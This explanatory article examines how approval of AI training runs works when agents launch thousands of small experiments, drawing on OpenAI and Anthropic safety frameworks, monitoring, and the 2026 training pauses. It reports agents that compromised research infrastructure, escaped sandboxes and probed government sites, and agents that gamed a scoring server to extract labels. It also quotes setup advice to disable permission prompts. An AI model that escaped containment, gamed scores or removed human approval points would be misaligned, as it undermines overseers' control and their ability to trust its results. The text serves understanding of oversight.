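# Approving training runs when AI agents launch thousands of small experiments

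## Training runs, small experiments and the agents that launch them

A training run is one continuous computing job that sets or changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. Training runs range from five minutes on one chip to months on tens of thousands of chips. AI companies put the largest ones through go/no-go approval, in which named people decide beforehand whether the run may start. A run needs this approval if its size, cost or some other property exceeds a set level, called the approval threshold.

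Researchers run many more small experiments than large training runs, using them to test ideas before committing to a large run. Until recently a person launched each small run, so working hours limited the total. AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run commands and work for long stretches on their own, now launch many of these runs, and nobody approves them individually. If much of the next model's improvement comes from these runs, approval of the large run may control much less than it appears to.

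### From raw text to a working model

Companies build a large language model in stages. Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest. The model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token, and after every batch an algorithm nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the predictions a little better. Over trillions of tokens the average prediction error, called the loss, goes down. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model can compress the information in text. (Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.)

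Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on narrower data or tasks, such as a few thousand good answers to legal questions. In a reinforcement learning (RL) run, the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored (for example, on whether a program passes its tests), and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. According to Kaplan, the RL stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Pretraining loss does not reflect what the model learns at this stage.

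During training, the company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Fine-tuning and RL both start from a checkpoint, so a very short run can begin with everything that months of pretraining put into the model.

A company's main recipe is the code, data and settings it uses to train its leading models. Teams test most entries in the recipe with small runs. The typical small run is an ablation, which changes or removes one element of a training method to measure its effect. To test a filter on its web data, for example, a team trains two small models that differ only in the filter, then compares their loss. Teams also use small runs to try out learning rates or a new mixture of data, or to check whether a model learns anything from a batch of RL tasks. When a result looks good, somebody has to decide whether to add the change to the main recipe. This is an adoption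 decision, as is the decision to use a trained checkpoint.

### How large and how small

Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. For pretraining, a simple rule gets close to the true total:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $C$ is total FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters (treated as weights) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations.

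Applied to three runs, the first two invented and the third real, the rule gives:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Time, at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ablation | 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 50 minutes on 1 chip |
| Larger trial | 3 billion | 60 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 12 hours on 64 chips |
| Pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10 weeks on 16,000 chips |

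The third row describes a model that Meta released in 2024. It is included because Meta published both numbers, which the companies with the strongest models mostly do not. The assumed chip speed is about what an Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of that period, sustains in practice. One such pretraining run uses as much computation as 32 million of the small ablations, or 35,000 of the larger trials.

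When the rule is applied to a mixture-of-experts model, where only part of the network works on any one token, $N$ should count only the active parameters. RL runs need an extra term for generating the attempts the model learns from, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The total FLOP is also a poor measure of how capable the resulting model is. Fine-tuning the 405-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly as much as twenty small ablations, but it produces a very large model with altered behaviour, while the ablations produce only small models with little capability.

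### Why companies experiment at small scale first

The obvious reason to test ideas in small experiments is that they use little computation. Trying a thousand ideas once each at the smallest size in the table uses about 0.003% of the computation of the large run.

That would be no bargain if small runs taught nothing about large ones. They do, because loss falls in a regular way as computation grows, a pattern that OpenAI researchers described in 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A common form of the curve is

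$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of computation removes, and researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ from the runs they have done. So a team trains a ladder of models, say at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP, once with the new idea and once without, fits a curve to each set, and extends both curves to the size of the planned run. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for this sort of reason: it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

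The forecast can be wrong. An idea that lowers $a$ but also lowers $b$ helps in small runs and hurts in large ones, and three small runs may not be enough to estimate $b$ accurately and catch this. Some problems, such as unstable training, appear only in large models. This is why researchers test promising ideas at gradually larger scales, dropping most of them along the way, and why a company still learns a lot from the large run.

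OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes a similar process. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design used in nearly all current language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, so the speed of research depends largely on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets the results.

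Each experiment is cheap, but together they are expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI spent around 5 billion dollars on research computation in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models rather than on the final training runs of the models it released. That estimate covers one company in one year, before agents did much of the work. It also combines ablations with large unsuccessful runs, so it does not measure how much computation falls below an approval threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that AI companies report how they divide their computation, how much research AI performs, and how well people oversee the agents.

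### How much of the work agents now do

Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays, of eight hours each, for every human workday. OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November and subtitled "The jagged frontier", extended the figures to October. By then agents averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and more than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once.

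Spending rose even faster. The median researcher used a little over $600 of agent time a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and $2,400 in October. Spending therefore doubled twice in about two months, which fits the rate Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

Hours and dollars measure inputs, and an agent can run for eight hours without achieving anything. The number of experiments is a more relevant measure. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with the spread of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But the company also had far more computation available than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway, and the figures do not separate the two causes.

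On whether the agents succeed, the November figures, as The Rundown AI relays them, concern tasks that researchers delegated and agents finished without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models probably explain part of this. But the mix of tasks changed over the same months, and the rate would also rise if researchers had learned which tasks to hand over. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success for its September figures, and found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

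Success rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from the November figures that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that serves a finished model. Agents thus already monitor runs fairly well, and OpenAI names monitoring as one of the uses that grew most noticeably between January and August.

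Anthropic uses a different measure, the number of agents working at once. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes the company's statement that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. If 30,000 agents each kept one chip busy with small runs, together they would use as much computation as the Llama pretraining run in about five weeks. This is only arithmetic, since many of the agents write code or read logs and train nothing. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) counts only interactive agents and reports that by August their hours outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1 across the company.

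Anthropic also grades its research and development work by automation level, from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI is fully autonomous. AL1 and AL2 cover lighter kinds of help. At AL3, labeled "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of the work under close human direction, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. At the next level, evidently AL4, AI "leads" the work, which The Rundown AI explains as completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

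Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, so roughly two thirds is at AL3, with a person close by. The 26% is less reliable than it looks, because the index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It is also not comparable to OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on delegated tasks, not a share of all work.

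Neither company's figures directly measure how much faster the models improve as a result. The best outside attempt to measure this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated Anthropic's improvement on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged AI assistance the likely cause of most of the acceleration. The assessment had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

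### What people still do

OpenAI says that people still set the goals of its research, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Its usage data are consistent with this. The company sorted the text its agents produced using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Agent output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of it. That small share is limited evidence that people still do the planning, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out.

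Anthropic describes nearly the same division of work, with Claude matching or outperforming skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, while people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to hand over these decisions to AI too, but agree that for now senior staff such as chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

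The boundary is already less clear for ideas. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The decisions that both companies list as human come before the experiments, when someone picks the problem, or after them, when someone weighs the results and considers a larger run. Neither list includes launching an individual experiment.

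## Go/no-go approval of a single large run

Named people give go/no-go approval, so it is clear afterwards who agreed to the run. They decide beforehand, when little would be lost by refusing. The run does not start unless someone signs.

Companies also control training runs by monitoring them, reviewing them afterwards and rationing chips. Each of these controls is easy to mistake for approval.

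Monitoring applies to a run already under way, and the run continues by default. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes one such system. Small detectors read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation the monitored models use to generate output.

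A reviewer who sees a run only after it has finished can keep a checkpoint out of use or change the rules for the next run, but cannot undo anything the model did to other systems during training.

Budget allocation gives a team a fixed amount of chip time and lets the team choose what to run. The team can use a thousand chip-hours to test a data filter or to fine-tune the company's strongest checkpoint. If a run is too big for any team's allocation, its sponsor has to ask for more chips, and whoever grants them has in effect approved the run. An agent can launch small experiments without such a request as long as its team has enough chip time left.

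### Why approval suits a large run

Approval works for the largest runs mainly because they are rare. Even a company that started one every month could give its senior staff a long document to review each time. Small runs are far more common. If a tenth of Anthropic's 30,000 agents each launched one five-minute run an hour, there would be 3,000 runs an hour, and spending one minute on each would require fifty full-time reviewers on duty at all times.

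Large runs also cost enough to justify the time spent reviewing them. At an assumed 2 dollars per chip-hour, the Llama 3.1 pretraining run would cost about 53 million dollars. Two working weeks of a reviewer's time, at 200 dollars an hour, would add 16,000 dollars, or 0.03%. By comparison, a five-minute run on one chip costs 17 cents, and one minute of the same reviewer's time costs twenty times that. The company also has its own reasons to check the plan for a large run, since a bug found in week eight wastes most of the money.

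Before a large run, somebody has to reserve the chips, prepare the data and do a series of smaller runs to predict the result, so they can write the case for the run while they plan it. But an agent may choose its next small experiment a minute after reading the result of the last one, so there may be no plan to review beforehand.

Ownership carries over better to small runs. A large run has a leader who answers for it, and a small run at least belongs to the researcher whose agent launched it. But that researcher may have four or more agents working at once and may never learn that the run took place. An investigator can use the name in the log to find whom to ask, but not as evidence that anyone made a decision about the run.

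Finally, people can stop a large run partway through and resume it later from a saved checkpoint without losing much work. OpenAI can now cut off a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safeguards. That delay is negligible in a ten-week run but takes up 12% of a five-minute one, and somebody has to notice a problem before giving the instruction. In August OpenAI was aiming to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, by which time a five-minute run would be over.

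That matters a great deal if the model could do harm during the run, for example if it has tools and finds a way onto the internet. It matters less if the danger comes from the resulting weights, because the company can still delete the checkpoint.

A five-minute run has one of these features, an owner, only in a weak form, and it barely has the others. These features determine whether approval is practical, not how dangerous a run is. A short fine-tune of a very capable checkpoint is poorly suited to approval and may still be dangerous.

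### OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training

The most detailed public procedure for approving a training run is in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026. A safety case, an idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases for AI as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI makes the argument earlier, before or during training, which is harder because the finished model does not exist yet and cannot be tested. The evidence has to come from smaller runs and earlier checkpoints. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

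The document must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The fullest account of its contents is 卜淑情's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Under alignment training, the team explains how it lowers the chance that the run teaches the model bad behaviour. People and automated tools review the training data, and the team adjusts the graders that score the model's attempts. Agents look for RL tasks that let a model score highly without doing the work, and fix them. The team also tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

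Containment covers the sealed-off environments, or sandboxes, in which the model runs code, and the infrastructure under them. OpenAI wants several layers of protection, with its own testers continually attacking them, and tamper-proof records of everything agents do in RL training, evaluation and internal use. The records apply to RL runs of any size, which is feasible because a computer can log a five-minute run as easily as a long one.

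OpenAI asks that monitoring have high recall (miss few cases of known kinds of misbehaviour) and that someone acknowledge each high-priority alert by a fixed deadline.

Once the document exists, another team member looks for flaws in its argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to reply. The report's independence depends on whom the dissenter works for, but it gives the approvers a second view of the evidence. Otherwise, they would have only the word of people who want the run to start.

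The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI also holds the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and the response to any incident, and considers this in their performance reviews. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, these leaders include the heads and vice-presidents of research. One veto may therefore belong to the person responsible for completing the run, which makes the head of safety and the chief scientist the more independent checks. Busy approvers may also approve runs without exercising judgment. Auditors and internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, get enough access to check that the safety case holds.

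After approval, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert before its deadline. This is stricter than the August arrangement, in which people had to pause the run themselves, because an unanswered alert at three in the morning now pauses it. However, the rule only requires someone to acknowledge the alert, so a tired engineer can do that and let the run continue.

OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run as soon as someone finds a problem that undermines a safety case, such as a new security hole. Several runs can depend on the same sandbox, so one flaw can invalidate several approvals.

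OpenAI applies these requirements to "any frontier reinforcement learning training run" and says the document must exist before the run continues. 卜淑情 writes that it must exist before a run starts or continues. OpenAI's wording does not cover pretraining or its ablations, however large they are, and it is unclear whether it covers small RL runs. If "frontier" refers to the size of the run, a five-minute trial is exempt. If it refers to the model, the same trial on the newest checkpoint needs a safety case, a dissenting report, a reply and the agreement of every senior leader on the list.

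OpenAI's monitoring rules from August point to the second reading. They apply to all RL training and evaluations with tools, whatever the size of the run, on any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But monitoring is automatic, so OpenAI can extend it to every small run with some extra computation. Nobody could write a dissenting report for each one. In practice OpenAI would have to exempt small runs or let one safety case cover many of them. A shared safety case seems more natural, since most of the required argument concerns the sandbox, the monitors and the training data, which many runs share.

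OpenAI was still introducing this procedure in September and expected to revise it within weeks. The description is good evidence of how the company thinks approval should work, but it doesn't show how often its leaders refuse a run.

### Who signs, and at what moment

Most company safety frameworks place the decision later, at release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy since 2023, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. For a model with "High" capability in some dangerous area, the safeguards must be ready before release. They must be in place during development only if the model reaches the next level, "Critical", and this applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Both requirements depend on what the model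 can do, so a run of any size could produce a model that they cover. However, OpenAI has to measure the capability before either requirement applies, and in a fast-moving project it may not do so until after the run that produced the model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, applies even later. Its risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has already deployed externally and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight.

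Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also tied their decisions to capability. In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to share it with the board before going ahead. The policy called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. This meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute (the computation used multiplied by the efficiency of the training method relative to an earlier one) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Under the six-month test, a long series of small runs could trigger an assessment even if no single run was large. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, which reached version 3.4 in July 2026. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a corporate governance body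 to accept a safety case before the general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level. It also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

| Rule | Who decides | What triggers the decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Release at High capability; development at Critical capability |
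| OpenAI, training guidelines of September 2026 | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Starting or continuing a frontier RL run |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A notably more capable model |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | A corporate governance body | General release; some large-scale internal use |

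Only the September guidelines have leaders approve the training run itself. Over the preceding summer, OpenAI had concluded that its existing framework did not go far enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still hypothetical. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

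### What OpenAI's pauses stopped

OpenAI stopped frontier training twice between July and September 2026, providing a rare opportunity to see the effects of a no-go decision inside a large AI company. Both decisions interrupted work already in progress, so they are better evidence about the power to stop training than about the power to refuse approval before it starts.

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are the closed software environments in which models run code during RL. The company also stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed the workloads individually and let some resume under tighter controls. For two weeks it did no RL training on the latest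 models it meant to release, except for some experiments on its new Astra models. OpenAI reports that these Astra-class experiments took place between 20 July and 6 August, and that most of them, measured by the chips they used, tested the new security and safety measures. It does not specify what the rest were for.

Even after the two weeks, the largest RL run on OpenAI's schedule stayed on hold. In the meantime, the company carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. This order is sensible, and it shows why a company can't simply treat small runs as lesser versions of the run awaiting approval. The approvers need evidence from the small runs, and nobody could collect it for the first safety case if every small run had to wait for a safety case of its own.

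The second stop came on 25 September. Five days earlier, an agent in a closed test environment had got around its network restrictions and reached an outside service. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and any tool-using work by its newest generation of models, while ChatGPT and the services it sells to developers carried on. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, links the decision to a different set of incidents, which OpenAI had disclosed hours before. Condon also quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It expected to have to pause again.

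OpenAI applied this pause to a generation of models, with no minimum run size, so in principle it stopped a five-minute trial on the newest checkpoint as well as a run of several weeks. It did not cover work on older models.

In the September incident, an alert went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. That response was quick for a long run but would be too slow for a short one. The run had already penalised this kind of escape during training, which was evidently not enough to prevent it. OpenAI decided never to restart the run and to begin a new one with more alignment measures.

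By 23 October OpenAI had resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during frontier training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. The pause lasted four weeks at most. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presents sandboxing as the main safeguard at the research stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that a workload now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Like the automatic pause for unanswered alerts, this control can cover short runs as well as long ones, because no person has to act in time.

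In August, according to Axios, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But by the end of September, 北京商报 reports, Anthropic had frozen the configuration of some RL training environments for its frontier models and paused non-essential training, after its own models had escaped test environments at outside evaluators.

### Where the processors went

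When a company stops a run, it can use the chips for something else. On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and allowed it to run only in higher-security environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class RL work fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

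Those three figures are enough to work out roughly how the chips were divided. Let $A$ be Astra's allocation before the restriction and $O$ the allocation of all other models. The gain elsewhere equals 85% of Astra's loss:

$$0.172 \times O \approx 0.85 \times 0.592 \times A$$

so $O$ was about 2.9 times $A$. Astra's share of the RL work that OpenAI analysed went from about 25% to 11%, and the total shrank by only 2%. The restriction did what it was meant to do to Astra and had almost no effect on how much RL training the company did.

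OpenAI interprets this as substitution, and adds that researchers reported finding other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. It concludes more broadly that computation under new restrictions will naturally flow to other uses inside a research organisation. That is plausible, but the evidence covers one week at one company. Other teams were also still moving their work into the hardened environments in August, so some of the 17.2% may be work that was resuming after the July shutdown and would have resumed without any restriction on Astra. The figures also cover only certain RL workloads, so they don't show whether chips moved into or out of pretraining.

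The July shutdown, by contrast, sharply reduced RL computation, because OpenAI had closed a service that many kinds of RL run relied on, and researchers could not get around that by switching models. The effect of a stop therefore depends heavily on what is stopped. Stopping one run or model frees chips for the rest, while closing shared infrastructure slows everything that uses it, including safety research. This is presumably why OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first.

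Stopping a run halts the model's training, prevents the model from doing more harm through the tools it had during the run, and gives the company time. OpenAI used the two weeks it gained in July and August to harden its research environments and attack them itself.

But stopping a run does not undo the effects of what the model has already produced. If another model was trained on its outputs, or had its attempts graded by it, that model may have picked up its faults. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for tracing every such use so that the company can undo the effects where necessary. Where agents launch thousands of runs, one checkpoint may have influenced a great many of them.

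Pausing a run also does not stop the research behind it. While OpenAI's largest RL run was on hold in August, the company's researchers were launching experiments at a record rate. OpenAI has not published how many of those experiments led to improvements, or how many improvements went into the paused run. If even a few did, the plan that eventually came up for approval was for a stronger model than the one OpenAI had put on hold.

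## How agents run experiments, and where people still decide

Agents usually run small experiments in a loop. The agent proposes a change to a training method, edits the code, trains a model for a few minutes or hours and gets a score. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries something else. A person sets up the loop and reads the results, but doesn't have to be present while it runs.

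Researchers have long worked this way with ablations, only more slowly, and with a person looking at each result before starting the next run. In a fully automated loop, that person's decisions all come before the first run:

| Step | Who decides during the loop | What a person fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | The agent | The goal, and sometimes a direction to explore |
| Edit the code | The agent | Which files the agent may edit |
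| Train | The agent starts the run | The time limit, the chips and often the data |
| Score the model | Nobody; a program computes the score | The metric and the test data |
| Keep or discard | The agent, mostly by rule | The rule |
| Repeat | The agent | The deadline, if there is one |

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a minimal version of this loop that anyone with one suitable chip could run. It gives an agent a working setup for training a small language model and lets the agent experiment overnight.

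Only three files matter. A person writes the agent's instructions in plain English in `program.md`. The agent edits `train.py`, which contains the model's design, the training loop and the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), and may change anything in it. Neither the person nor the agent edits `prepare.py`, which prepares the data and computes the score.

Every run trains for exactly five minutes, not counting startup, so the agent gets through about 12 experiments an hour. The fixed time makes comparisons fair even if the agent doubles the size of the model, because the larger model trains on fewer tokens. It also favours changes that improve results within five minutes, whether or not they help in a longer training run.

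The score is bits per byte, a form of the loss that does not depend on how the model cuts up its text. Loss per token would be misleading here, since a model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions and each one is harder. So the program adds up the loss over a whole test text and divides by the text's length in bytes:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

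Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits. Suppose one model splits a 4,000-byte text into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 2.8 nats, and another splits it into 800 tokens with an average loss of 3.4 nats. The second model has a higher loss per token, but it is the better model because it needs 0.98 bits per byte, while the first needs 1.01.

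If the score falls, the agent saves the new code as the baseline for the next experiment. Otherwise, it goes back to the old code. This rule leaves some room for discretion. According to Verdent, a company that makes coding tools, Karpathy's instructions say that a tiny improvement isn't worth keeping if it makes the code ugly, while a change that deletes code without losing performance is always worth keeping.

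The instructions also include the line "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue", because the human may be asleep. Karpathy also suggests that users disable all permissions, the prompts a coding agent normally shows before it acts. This removes the last point at which a person could approve or refuse a single run. The rule against editing `prepare.py` then depends largely on the agent following instructions, since none of Karpathy's setup steps locks the file.

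VentureBeat reports that the agent lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 in one overnight run of 126 experiments. Karpathy then left it to tune a somewhat larger model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. (At twelve runs an hour, it could have done only 576, so probably some runs crashed early or Karpathy used more than one chip.) Applied together to a larger model that the agent had not tuned, these changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is an 11% reduction on code Karpathy had thought was already well tuned. Because the changes also worked on the larger model, it is unlikely that most of them were flukes.

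*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the objection that this is little more than AutoML, a family of older methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker, because a language model can write any code and learn from its earlier experiments. This difference matters a lot for who decides, because a person who sets up an AutoML search normally lists the options in advance and so has seen, at least in outline, everything the search can try, while nobody had seen Karpathy's 700 changes in any form before the agent made them.

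### Nine agents on one alignment problem

Autoresearch follows a single line of search, with each experiment building on the last successful one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in parallel on an open problem in alignment research.

The problem is how to train a strong model when the only supervisor available is weaker than the model. People may find themselves in that position with future AI systems, so researchers study a version in which a small model stands in for the people. The small model labels the training data and gets some of it wrong, and the larger model has to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes. In the main task, the models judged which of two chat replies was better. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

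$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S - W}{G - W}$$

$W$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $S$ is the strong student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and $G$ is the accuracy the student would reach if it trained on correct labels. For example, if $W$ were 60%, $G$ were 80% and $S$ were 64.6%, the PGR would be 0.23.

That was the best result two of the researchers got in seven days of tuning four published methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a total cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' working environments, so an agent could measure its performance only by sending its predictions to a separate server, which returned a score.

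Besides the problem, the data and the server, people gave each agent a deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) or reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without separate directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had. Agents also did worse when the researchers prescribed a workflow of proposing ideas, planning, coding and testing. Agents that planned their own work did better because they tended to try an idea in a small experiment before testing it more extensively.

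The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a set of maths questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and stopped using the teacher. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing the prediction for a single test example and watching whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

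Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. But the agents could submit as often as they liked and kept whatever scored well, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. Testing the methods on data that wasn't used in the search is a better check. The best method did well on such data, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still twice what people had achieved. The runner-up reached 0.75 on maths and made the coding results worse.

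The researchers then tried an idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this idea as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The method uses the strong model's own leanings to guess which of the teacher's labels are wrong, then corrects them and retrains. On the production data, those leanings were too weak to correct much, and the researchers suspect this was because they asked the model only for a one-letter answer. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how the top-scoring method would have performed, but it shows that 800 hours of successful search on small models can produce a method that makes no measurable difference to a large one.

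### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Goes along with a user's mistaken belief |
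| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when pressed |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group affect what it writes |
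| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours searching for methods, sharing a leaderboard and a forum. Each method could use one chip for about 30 minutes. A program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed on each of three to five benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

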